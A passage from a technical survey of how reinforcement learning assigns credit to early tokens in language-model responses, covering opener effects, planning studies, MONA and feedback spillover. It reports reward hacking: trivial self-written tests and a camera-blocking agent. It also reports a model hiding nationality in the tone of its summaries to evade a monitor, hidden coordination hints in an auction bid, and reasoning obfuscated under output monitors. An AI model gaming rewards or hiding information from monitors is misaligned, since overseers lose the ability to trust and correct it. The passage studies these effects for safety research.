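| Resets at a located error | The outcome of complete solutions; also that of new endings if the reset goes back to the start | Yes, but later steps get most of the extra training |
| Potential-based shaping | The change in potential plus all later rewards | Yes, exactly as without shaping |
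| Attention-based credit | Its share of the final score plus all later shares | Yes |
| Shapley credit, with later credit passed back | Its contribution to the finished text plus that of later segments | Yes |
| Step labels from continuations | The chance of success after its step | Yes, even if each step is its own episode |
| Validity scores, summed over later steps | The validity of its own step and of those that follow | Yes, if it leads to steps the grader accepts |
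| Lowest later score (PURE) | The worst step score from there on | Yes, if it helps to avoid weak steps |
| Human step labels, each step its own episode (Uesato and colleagues) | The grader's score for its own step | Only as far as the annotators looked ahead |
| Validity scores, each step its own episode | The validity of its own step | No |

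## Base and trained models compared token by token

An opener gets credit for what follows it, so training may change which openers a model uses. The most direct way to measure this change is to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, token by token. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, does this mainly for Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, meaning one that has only learned to predict text. It compares the base model with two versions trained on mathematics using rewards based on a check of the final answer. SimpleRL was trained with GRPO, and DAPO with a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty for departing from the reference model and lets a token's probability rise further in each update.

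### Where the probabilities change

The trained model wrote 32 responses to each AIME problem. At every position, Meng and colleagues gave both models the same text so far and compared their probabilities for the next token. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two models' probabilities and M is the average of P and Q, the divergence is

JS = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

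The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the two models assign the same probabilities to every token and log 2, about 0.69, when they have no possible token in common. If the base model gives two tokens 50 percent each and the trained model gives them 90 and 10 percent, the divergence is about 0.10, which is the threshold Meng and colleagues used for a large change.

On AIME 2024, the divergence between the base and trained models was close to zero at more than 83 percent of positions under DAPO and more than 98 percent under SimpleRL. On average, it was highest near the start of the response, fell through the middle and rose slightly towards the end. Meng and colleagues link the early peak to choices about the overall approach, and the late rise to formatting the answer and stopping. Individual responses followed this pattern much less closely, with large changes scattered throughout. Three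 other models, one of them from a different developer, Mistral, showed the same general pattern.

Training mostly reordered tokens that the base model already ranked highly. At positions where the change was large, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80 percent of the time under DAPO and more than 90 percent under SimpleRL. Only about 5 percent of the DAPO model's top tokens had a probability below 1 percent in the base model. This is unsurprising because the policy trains on its own responses, so a token it almost never samples is rarely rewarded.

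Low divergence later in the response can be misleading because both models continue from text that already contains the trained model's opener. If that opener would lead the base model to a better solution too, the two models will agree from then on, even if the base model would never have started that way. A change of direction therefore shows up only where it happens, even if the rest of the response is entirely different from what the base model would have written alone.

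### Swapping tokens between the models

To find out whether the few large changes matter, Meng and colleagues mixed the two models within a single response, a procedure they call cross-sampling. In the forward version, the base model generates the response, but the trained model supplies the next token wherever the divergence exceeds a threshold (between 0.03 and 0.1 in these runs). In the reverse version, the trained model generates the response and the base model supplies the tokens at those positions. The table gives the average number of swaps per response at which accuracy reached roughly the other model's level, excluding swaps in which both models picked the same token.

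| Training and test | Trained model's tokens in base responses | Accuracy (%) | Base model's tokens in trained responses | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 38 (3.9% of tokens) | 8.2 → over 25 | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5 → under 8.3 |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3 → over 14 | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7 → under 4 |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2 → over 44 | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8 → under 8.5 |
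| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 (6.5%) | 5 → over 33 | 181 (9.9%) | 32 → under 4.5 |

Swapping 13 tokens was enough to lift the base model past SimpleRL's own score on AIME 2025, and swapping about 30 was enough to erase SimpleRL's gains. Most of the swapped tokens were reasonable alternatives that a human reader might consider interchangeable. Their positions mattered, however. When Meng and colleagues replaced tokens at random positions with DAPO's choices, accuracy rose much more slowly. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a companion paper from the same team, reports the same contrast for other pairs of models.

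Cross-sampling also gives some idea of how much the opening contributes. Meng and colleagues capped the number of swaps, starting from the beginning of the response, and let the first model finish alone after the last allowed swap. The first few swaps made a measurable difference, but accuracy kept climbing steadily as the cap rose. If only the opening mattered, accuracy would have jumped and then levelled off. Since the swaps always came in order, the experiment does not show how much the late ones would achieve without the early ones.

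### Forcing the first word

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the opening word separately from that of later tokens. Training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent, and the trained model consistently began with "Alright, I have this problem". When the base model wrote the responses but used the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, about 4 percent of positions, it reached 18.4 percent. When the researchers supplied only the word "Alright" and the base model wrote the rest, it reached 13.2 percent, which was 35 percent of the gain from training. The later replacements added another 5.2 points.

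Because the checker reads only the final answer, "Alright" can help only by steering the tokens that follow it. The size of this effect is uncertain. Supplying "Alright, I" instead gave 11.6 percent accuracy, only 17 percent of the gain, and the base model's accuracy varied between about 8.2 and 10.3 percent from run to run. The replacements were also less concentrated at the start than one might expect, with 26 percent of them in the first fifth of the response, across 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts.

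*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect in Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose training data is public. The researchers searched for short openers that made the base model's answers agree with one another, without using the correct answers. The best opener was a period, a blank line and the word "Okay". Starting the base model's answers with it raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for the version trained with reinforcement learning. In a further training run, reinforcement learning raised the probability of this opener from 0.14 to 0.65. The base and trained models differed most at the first two tokens and very little after that.

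The effect of starting a response with "Okay" comes from the text the model learned from earlier. The word opens 83 percent of the machine-written reasoning examples in a late stage of Olmo's text training. Wang and colleagues repeated a shortened version of that stage with "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout. Before the replacement, starting a response with "Chicken" gave 2.4 percent accuracy on MATH-500. Afterward it gave 37.2 percent, about the same as "Okay" in the same model. Text prediction had therefore linked the opener to careful reasoning before reinforcement learning made it more common.

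The two studies differ on how much of the gain the opener can account for. They used different models and length limits. Wang and colleagues also searched for the most effective opener, while Zhang and colleagues copied the one that training had produced. The effect also depends on the model, since Wang and colleagues found no opener that worked for Llama-3.1-8B. Still, both studies support the steering effect more directly than the curve of divergence by position does, because they change the opener and measure what happens to the answer.

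### An early peak without a final reward

Supervised fine-tuning involves no reward, so it is a useful comparison for that curve. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 solutions from a dataset derived from DeepSeek-R1. The changes were larger and spread over the whole response, but they were still greatest near the start. A peak at the start therefore does not by itself show that a reward at the end of the response shaped the opener.

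The comparison is loose, though, because the early peaks in the two kinds of training could have different causes. The example solutions came from another model with its own way of beginning, so imitating them would change the first words in any case. A closer control would use the same model, problems and grader but train each step only on its own score, as Uesato and colleagues did with their process grader.

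One likely cause that applies to both is the number of options. Halfway through a calculation, the next digit usually follows from what comes before it, and training can hardly change a token that already has a probability of 99 percent. A solution can begin in many ways. Among 16 responses to the same AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues counted 15.6 different openings on average from their base model and 3.2 from the trained one. The usual measure of this freedom is entropy,

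H = −Σ p log p

summed over all possible next tokens. It is 0 if one token is certain and log n if n tokens are equally likely. Meng and colleagues found that the positions that stayed the same were mostly ones with low entropy. This can't be the whole explanation, because DAPO also changed some choices about which the base model had been confident. To isolate the effect of position, one would have to compare first tokens with later tokens of the same entropy.

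Wide choice also makes each update larger. According to *On the Direction of RLVR Updates*, the gradient at a sampled token, measured at the scores from which the network computes its probabilities, has size

2 |w| (1 − p)

where p is the token's probability and w is, in essence, the weight that the response's reward gives to all its tokens. With the same w, a token with probability 0.05 gets a push of 1.9 |w| and a token with probability 0.99 gets 0.02 |w|, about a hundredth as much. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, confirm that sampled tokens tend to have low probabilities where entropy is high. So one reward can move an uncertain opener much further than a predictable later token, whether or not the opener helped. In a limited training run, this can leave some incidental reinforcement behind.

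The model also gets the most training at the first position, since every response to a prompt starts there. What it learns about how to begin probably transfers between prompts, since "Okay" can start a solution to almost any problem. These effects would speed up learning at the first token even if later choices mattered just as much.

### First words become more predictable

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) tracks the entropy of the first token during training with a reward model instead of an answer check. The first token depends only on the prompt, so its entropy is easy to compare between versions of a model. Tomihari fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on example responses and then trained it with GRPO. First-token entropy fell with each pass through the data. In a separate test, Tomihari divided the data by reward and trained for one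 pass on each part. Entropy averaged 2.439 with the low-reward data and 1.516 with the high-reward data. In natural logarithms, these averages correspond to a choice among about eleven equally likely tokens and among four or five, respectively. The figures varied widely between prompts.

Tomihari's explanation works even if the opener does not help the text that follows. The network's internal representations of different texts were quite similar, so rewarding a token in one context also tends to raise its probability in others. The sampled token is usually one that was already likely, and a positive reward makes it more likely. This is the effect of a single sample. Equal rewards cancel out on average, so a steady fall in entropy also requires either sampling noise or some openers that lead to higher scores.

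By the end of training, a model's favored first token may no longer have an advantage over the alternatives. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-trained model, gives one first token a very high probability on GSM8K, yet its accuracy is almost the same after any of its 20 most likely first tokens. The base version of Gemma4-31B spreads its probability more widely, and its accuracy falls after less likely first tokens. The instruction-trained version puts nearly all its probability on one first token, even though its accuracy hardly depends on which token comes first.

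As in the example of the plain and set-up openers, the model may have learned to continue well after any opener, yet still prefer one that no longer helps. Training on the developers' example responses could equally well have fixed the first word before any reinforcement learning. Either way, a very predictable opener in a finished model is weak evidence that the opener is still useful.

### Preference data with most of the signal up front

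The preference data used to train a reward model can carry most of its signal in the early text of each response. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on pairs of responses, one preferred over the other, after cutting both to the same fraction of their length. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of pairs in which one response is known to be better. With the Skywork dataset, the model trained on full responses scored 75.85 percent, and the one trained on the first 40 percent of each response scored 76.35 percent. Accuracy dropped to about 70 percent when only the first third or quarter remained.

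Each preference label compares two complete responses. When the second half of each response was cut off, the reward model's overall score hardly changed. It would have learned less if the second half had often decided the label, so the beginnings must contain most of what a reward model can learn from these labels. A policy trained with such a reward model can therefore get more reward directly by improving its beginnings, apart from any effect they have on later text. This would be true even if training credited each token only with its own reward.

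Although the overall score improved by only half a point, the score on reasoning rose from 70.4 to 81.0 percent and the score on ordinary chat fell from 80.7 to 70.4. The effect of the 40 percent cut also differed between datasets. The overall score fell from 73.9 to 71.9 with UltraFeedback but rose from 66.0 to 69.7 with a third dataset, RLHFlow. To test whether the pattern came from the way language models write, one token after another, Qi and colleagues repeated the test with responses and preferences from people. The score was again almost the same, 69.9 percent against 70.1.

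Forty percent of a 500-token response is 200 tokens, far more than an opener, so shorter cuts are better evidence about first sentences. On UltraFeedback's own labels, accuracy averaged 88 percent with full responses and 70.5 percent with the first tenth. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the first tenth achieved a little over half of the full responses' improvement over chance. Annotators may still have read to the end, since a response that starts well usually continues well, and its beginning can therefore predict a verdict based on the whole. Because all the cuts kept the beginning, the experiment does not show whether the last 40 percent would have worked as well as the first.

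The same preference appears in policies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Qi and colleagues found that a DPO model differed most from its reference model in the early tokens. For the same total divergence, reward was higher when the DPO model wrote the beginning and the reference model wrote the rest than when the two models were blended throughout. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on only the first 40 percent of each response. Its length-adjusted win rate, judged by GPT-4o, was 24.85 percent, compared with 24.90 percent after training on full responses and 21.45 percent before training.

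Early signals in preference data cannot explain the AIME results, because an answer checker does not evaluate the opening of a response. The early peak in Meng and colleagues' models may therefore have a different cause from the one in DPO models, even if the two look alike.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found a similar concentration in safety training, which mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, where a model starts either to refuse or to comply. However, training on whole responses does not always concentrate its effects this way. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a method that trains in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens, well past the opening refusal.

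## Tasks where an early step can make later success easier

Comparing a model before and after training shows which early tokens changed, but they can change for several reasons. To isolate the changes that help later steps, researchers build tasks in which the first step can make the second easier in an obvious way. They then train one model whose first step is rewarded for helping the second, and train another myopically, meaning that each step is rewarded only for its own result.

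Researchers also call models myopic, which has caused confusion because a model can look ahead in at least three ways. Its internal state may already represent a word that it will write many tokens later. It may choose a token that is worse in itself because the whole response will then score higher. It may also choose words for their effect on later responses or conversations. A model can do one of these without doing the others.

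### What text prediction already provides

Representing later words helps a network predict the next one. For example, working out the upcoming noun helps it predict whether "a" or "an" comes next. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a less obvious reason for networks to represent information early. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, later positions read the internal states of earlier ones, and the training gradient flows back along the same connections. Training therefore shapes early states partly to improve predictions at later positions. After "The Eiffel Tower", for instance, a network begins to retrieve the tower's location, although the next word is probably "is".

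This does not extend to the choice of token. A comment under the essay gives a toy example, adapted here with invented numbers. Every text has two symbols. Half the texts are "00", and the other half begin with 1, followed by 0 or 1 at random. Beginning with 0 would make the second symbol trivial to predict, but text prediction does not train the model to begin with 0 more than half the time, because that would match the texts less well.

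An outcome reward would push the model toward starting with 0. If the model wrote both symbols and earned 1 whenever the second matched a hidden answer that follows the same rule, it would always succeed after 0 and only half the time after 1. Starting with 0 would therefore have an advantage of +0.25.

It is uncertain how much early computation exists only for later use. The essay describes informal experiments in which researchers blocked the gradient between positions in four models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. This reduced accuracy only slightly in the smallest model and more in the larger ones, though the essay gives no figures. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) found the same dependence on size. On an artificial dataset, a transformer learned to compute things early purely for later use. In natural language, especially in small models, most of the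 information that helped later seemed to have already helped predict the next token.

### A rhyme chosen before its line

The best-known evidence that a model represents a word before writing it comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, by training a more interpretable network to reproduce parts of its internal activity as "features", units that often stand for a recognizable concept. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line about hunger ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

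Lindsey and colleagues then changed these features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. It also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, dropping the comparison "like a starving", which suits a rabbit but not a habit. The same intervention at other positions had no effect. When they injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model had not planned or their method had missed the plan.

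In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a simpler method on 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal activity over first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single position near the end of a new first line. This usually switched the rhyme of the second line. To check whether the middle of the second line had been leading up to the rhyme, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance.

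The same thing happened in question answering. Pushing a model towards a noun that begins with a consonant made it write "a" more often and "an" less often, before the noun appeared.

Base models showed these effects too, so a model can learn to represent later words without any reward at the end of a response. The effects were generally stronger in instruction-tuned versions, but instruction tuning usually combines example responses with reinforcement learning, so it is unclear which of the two strengthened them. These experiments also don't require a model to choose a worse next token to get a better sentence. For example, writing "a" before "heart" is the best choice for both the next token and the sentence.

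### Neutral labels before offensive text

In a 2022 Alignment Forum post, Murphy and Megan tried to test whether a model chooses an early token because of the text that would follow it. Their prompts asked a model to choose at random between two labeled options. In a typical prompt, option A was a string of abuse and conspiracy theories, and option B was an offer to help. The labels are harmless, so a model that avoids "A" might do so because of the text that "A" would commit it to. They measured only each label's probability as the next token.

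Murphy and Megan averaged the difference in log-odds between the labels over 1,088 such prompts. As a control, they used 1,122 prompts in which both options were offensive or both were helpful. OpenAI's base GPT-3 models showed almost no preference. Of the four InstructGPT models, all but text-curie-001 clearly favored the label of the helpful option. On the control prompts, all four stayed close to even. The prompts recombine about 32 sets of options with about 25 templates, so Murphy and Megan advise readers to assume more uncertainty than their error bars show.

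They had expected this result to show that the models looked beyond the next token, but later found another explanation. In the prompt, "A" appears right next to the abuse. A model could have learned to avoid tokens associated with offensive text without anticipating that it would have to write any.

To separate the explanations, Murphy and Megan proposed comparing two sets of prompts. In one set, the label alone is a complete answer, while in the other the model would have to repeat the option in full, for example because the prompt describes a coin toss that decides which of two sentences to say. If a model avoids the offensive option more strongly when it would have to repeat that option, the text that would follow the label must be affecting the choice of label. If it avoids the option equally strongly in both sets, the association in the prompt probably explains the avoidance. They had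 begun this follow-up when they published.

A commenter on their post objected that a plain text predictor could pass this test as well. If the prompt introduces a dialogue with an assistant that never says anything offensive, a base model that predicts text well will avoid "A", because "A" makes offensive text more likely to follow and so fits the description badly. Murphy replied that such a prompt would explain the behavior by itself, and that the test is informative only without one. The commenter then suggested a harder case, in which developers train a second model to imitate the prompted one without seeing the prompt. The second model would avoid "A" too, although nothing in its instructions would explain why, and imitating one token at a time could be enough to teach it this.

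The objection seems right about what the test can show. Even a clear difference between the two sets of prompts would show only that the coming text influences the label, not that a reward for the whole response taught the model to use that text. Another comment suggests that text prediction might already produce expectations about later tokens, and that reinforcement learning then uses whichever ones raise the reward.

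Murphy and Megan note that most of these models did not go through RLHF. OpenAI had fine-tuned them on human demonstrations and on model-written samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Keeping only top-rated samples still works much like giving those samples an outcome reward of 1 and the rest 0, so the first token of a kept sample gains probability partly because of what came after it. But the human demonstrations carry no such signal, and the experiment cannot separate their influence from that of the rated samples.

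Later work has tested parts of the question. In their experiment with "a" and "an", Maar and colleagues left the prompt alone and changed only the planned noun, so an association in the prompt can't explain their result. But the experiment concerns grammar rather than reward. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* more directly addresses the trade-off between present and later reward, using a game in which a system plays the prisoner's dilemma against its past and future selves. Cooperating lowers the reward now and raises it at the next time step, so a system that maximizes only the present reward should never cooperate.

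Prompts can reveal what a finished model does, but finding out what taught it to do so requires changing the training.

### Writing the tests, then the code

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained the same model on the same scores with and without credit for later reward. In their main task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model reads a simple programming problem, writes ten tests, each with an input and the expected output, and then writes a program. Its reward for the program depends mostly on the share of those tests the program passes. Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which does not change during training, scores the tests. It checks that each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests together cover the problem.

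This allows what Farquhar and colleagues call a multi-step reward hack, a strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high reward in a way the designers would not want. The model can write tests that are correct but trivial, then pass them with a program that does not solve the problem. The score for the tests counts only a tenth as much as the score for the program, so ordinary reinforcement learning shapes the tests mainly through the program's score.

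Early in training, both ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA improved the models' programs. One problem required a function that capitalizes the first and last letters of every word in a string. After 300 to 400 training steps, the ordinary model tested its function on single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences. By about 500 steps, the ordinary model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the input unchanged. It later settled on programs that always return the same value.

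A small penalty for long programs probably encouraged this. The penalty is 0.002 per character, and returning the list unchanged takes eight fewer characters than sorting it, which reduces the penalty by 0.016. The difference is tiny, but a grader that ignores coverage doesn't lower the reward for repeated trivial tests.

Over ten runs with each method, ordinary reinforcement learning reached the higher measured reward, but MONA did better on good-quality held-out tests. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that the models sometimes tried the hack under both methods, but only ordinary reinforcement learning led them to use it regularly.

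Gemini 1.5 Flash already solved such problems well, so the prompt told it to act as a bad programmer and write an incorrect solution, which left room for improvement through training. Farquhar and colleagues believe that this affected exploration and learning in subtle ways. Both methods used this prompt, so it does not explain the difference between them, but it does make the rate of hacking a poor guide to the rate under an ordinary prompt.

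### What MONA removes from the update

Write r₁ for the weighted reward for the tests and r₂ for the reward for the program. Leaving out baselines, one episode of ordinary reinforcement learning contributes

∇log π(tests | problem) × (r₁ + r₂) + ∇log π(program | problem, tests) × r₂

to the gradient. MONA cuts the episode into two one-step episodes before the usual update, which gives

∇log π(tests | problem) × r₁ + ∇log π(program | problem, tests) × r₂

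The only difference is that the tests no longer receive r₂. The table shows the effect for two invented sets of tests. The thorough set is harder to get right, so the grader scores it slightly lower. The program passes 70 percent of the tests in that set.

| Tests | r₁ | r₂ | Credit for the tests, ordinary | Credit for the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
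| One trivial test, ten times | 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.10 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the trivial tests by 0.31, while MONA favors them by only 0.01. By these figures, neither method rewards thoroughness. The MONA-trained model's tests presumably stayed varied because the model already tended to write varied tests and training did little to discourage them.

Because MONA's update no longer credits a step for later rewards, the method generally relies on an overseer to judge how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. This approval is part of the step's own reward. Here, the score for the tests is an imperfect substitute for the overseer's approval. The model still has an incentive to make a step look good to the overseer, but none to prepare an exploit that earns reward later.

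As in mathematics, scoring each step separately does not settle the incentive. The hack disappeared only when later reward stopped flowing back.

The coding task shows that credit for later reward can corrupt an early step, but it involves little trade-off because the grader doesn't penalize trivial tests. Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, has a clearer trade-off. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every move. The episode ends once a camera detects a box going in, so the designers intend the agent to push in only one. But the agent can collect the reward twice if it first spends moves pushing a box in front of the camera to block its view.

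With ordinary PPO, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5 percent of cases and did what the designers intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA, the rates were 0.0 and 99.9 percent. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports these figures from the MONA team's released results. The agent is a small network that has never learned from text, so the result demonstrates the incentive but is only weak evidence of how readily a language model would respond to it.

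To rule out that MONA worked only by keeping the agent from discovering the trick, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the trick and learned the intended behavior in about as many steps as training from scratch had taken.

### Hiding a fact in the tone of a summary

Farquhar and colleagues' third task has two steps, like the coding task, but the early text influences the model's own later judgment. The model summarizes a loan application, then accepts or rejects it after reading only the summary. In the invented data, the applicant's nationality always predicts the correct decision, while their finances predict it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality in the summary. A correct decision earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3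 = 0.4.

Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this limit while rarely triggering the monitor. The model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and then to base its decision on the tone. Changing only the nationality in an application sharply reduced the model's reward. The MONA model stayed near the limit of 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its reward.

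The monitor probably did not cause the model to hide the information. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that mentioning nationality was rewarded, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

They also tested whether both steps had to learn for the hack to work, by giving the summaries to a copy of the model from before this training and comparing its decisions with the trained model's. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well, so the summaries relied on how the original model already read them. Later the trained model did much better because it had learned to read its own signals. The early step therefore gained first from the model's existing continuations, and the later tokens then learned to make better use of it.

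### The price of a short horizon

MONA normally gets less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning because it does not maximize total reward. How much useful ability it loses depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect approval, MONA finds the best policy for the whole task. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from that point on, MONA does at least as well as the expert. But MONA would struggle to discover a move like the 37th in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Strong players thought that move was a blunder, so human overseers would not have approved of it in advance.

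In Camera Dropbox, the researchers varied the quality of the approval and the number of steps over which reward could flow back. With poorer approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, and a longer horizon made it more likely to block the camera. The researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought needed only better monitoring.

Approval has to come from judging whether a step looks sensible, without seeing how it works out. Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve approval in the loan task by having a frozen model make the decision and scoring the summary by the result. The hack came back, because summaries with a revealing tone led the frozen model to decisions that earned higher reward. Step labels computed from continuations also bring the outcome back into mathematics training.

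Heath's study is a first attempt at learning such approval in Camera Dropbox. Two classifiers estimate the probabilities that a move belongs to the intended behavior and to the hack, and the reward is the difference between them. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under exact approval. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments used about a million. Heath attributes the low completion rate to insufficient training. If so, the absence of hacking is only weak evidence that learned approval prevents it, because an agent that has barely learned to push boxes may not have learned to block the camera either.

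MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the coding task, the model could still write a program that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output. Farquhar and colleagues recommend choosing steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate reliably.

### From two steps to the tokens of one response

The same mathematics applies here. The tests receive the program's reward for the same reason that an opener receives the reward for the text after it, and in both cases the model reads its own earlier words before it continues. Several differences make the two-step tasks favor this kind of strategy more than an ordinary response does.

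In the coding task, the tests written in the early step are part of the grader. A program that returns its input unchanged passes a sorting test only if the test's list is already sorted, so the choice of tests can change the score of an identical program. This is an extreme framing effect. An opener cannot change the score an automatic checker gives to the same final answer if the checker reads only that answer. It might have a weaker effect on a human or model judge, for example by restating the question in an easier form and leading the judge to grade the answer to that version.

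The loan task is closer to a single response, because the tone of the early text influences what the same model does next. But the model decides from the summary alone, without seeing the original application. In an ordinary response, later tokens can still use the prompt, so they depend less on the opening.

The number of choices also matters, because two large steps with a clear effect on each other give a much stronger signal than one sentence among hundreds of tokens. Even in a small task, training may not find the strategy that the incentive favors. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction game in which two models could have earned more by agreeing who should win each round. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the models tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding hints in their bids, but always returned to bidding against each other. The researchers attribute this to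 the learning setup, which had longer episodes and two models learning at once.

MONA would not change the incentives on an opener in an ordinary chat response, because the whole response is one step, however long it is. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending with a reward or a reply from the environment that the policy can take into account. The first word therefore still gets credit for the reward for everything after it, just as the first word of the tests gets credit for the score for all ten. Treating each sentence as a separate step would remove this credit, but an overseer would then have to judge an opener such as "Many people get this wrong" before seeing what follows.

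## A penalty on the final answer that changes the reasoning before it

When a grader reads the whole response, an opener may become more common just because the grader rewards its wording. Reasoning models allow a cleaner test because they write a chain of thought before the final answer, and developers can show the grader only the answer. The reasoning is then early text whose wording the grader can't reward directly.

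Developers also have a practical reason to grade this way. They use monitors, usually other language models, to read a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct such as cheating on a test. OpenAI showed in 2025 that training a model against such a monitor can produce misconduct that the monitor misses. It proposed training only against monitors that read just the final output. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether this leaves the reasoning unchanged. They found that penalizing a property of the output also made it rarer in the reasoning, an effect they call feedback spillover.

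### How the penalty gets into the reasoning

Write x for the prompt, z for the chain of thought and y for the final answer. The reward has two parts, both computed from y alone: r_task for a correct answer, and r_pen, which is zero or negative, for the unwanted property. The model writes z first and then y, so the log-probability of the whole response is log π(z | x) + log π(y | x, z), and the policy gradient becomes

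∇J = E[ (r_task + r_pen) (∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(y | x, z)) ]

Multiplied out, this gives four products, two of which contain the penalty:

E[ r_pen ∇log π(z | x) ] + E[ r_pen ∇log π(y | x, z) ]

The answer's penalty multiplies ∇log π(z | x), so it is part of the weight on every reasoning token. Averaged over the answers that could follow a given z, the penalty is the expected penalty after z. If the answer did not depend on the reasoning, this expected penalty would be the same after every z, and its product with ∇log π(z | x) would average to zero, as it does for any constant. But the model conditions its answer on the reasoning, and a phrase already in the text is more likely to appear again. Reasoning that tends to lead to penalized answers therefore loses probability. Drori and colleagues call this conditional feedback spillover. It is a steering effect with no direct or framing effect,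 because the grader is not given z.

The product with ∇log π(y | x, z) looks as if it trained only the answer, but the same weights write the reasoning. For one sampled response, an update of size η moves the weights by η r_pen ∇log π(y | x, z), and this changes the log-probability of any chain of thought z′ by approximately

η r_pen ∇log π(y | x, z) · ∇log π(z′ | x)

The dot denotes the inner product of the two gradients, which is positive when a weight change that makes y more likely also makes z′ more likely. Since r_pen is negative, penalizing y then makes z′ less likely too. This is parametric feedback spillover, and it would occur even if the answer never depended on the reasoning.

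The team's first experiment on the subject, reported in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025), shows how simple the parametric kind could be. The team trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles about which objects set off a detector, and penalized the word "detector" in the answer. The word also became rarer in the reasoning, and in some runs it disappeared. The researcher Tomek Korbak commented that training might just have lowered the last-layer weights that control this word, making it rarer everywhere. Korbak added that this explanation doesn't work for more complicated properties. For that reason, the team also tried penalties from a language model acting as a judge.

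Parametric spillover, which is distinct from credit assignment, complicates the tests for openers. An opener might become more common only because similar wording earned reward later in the response and training favored it there. Forcing the opener would not improve the score, so the increase would look like incidental reinforcement. But unlike noise, the increase would probably recur in a second training run with a different random seed. An opener can therefore become more common in every run without having an advantage.

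### Reward targeting and Mind and Face

Drori and colleagues propose a separate remedy for each kind of spillover. Reward targeting, which addresses the conditional kind, leaves the penalty out of the update to the reasoning tokens:

E[ r_task ∇log π(z | x) + (r_task + r_pen) ∇log π(y | x, z) ]

The reasoning still gets credit for leading to a correct answer, whereas MONA would cut off all later reward. Suppose, for example, that a model writes a certain expression in half of its chains of thought. The expression makes a correct answer, worth 1 point, slightly more likely. But the model then tends to repeat the expression in the answer, where it incurs a 1-point penalty.

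| Chain of thought | Correct answers | Penalized answers | Mean total reward | Ordinary advantage | Advantage with reward targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the expression | 80% | 60% | 0.20 | −0.175 | +0.025 |
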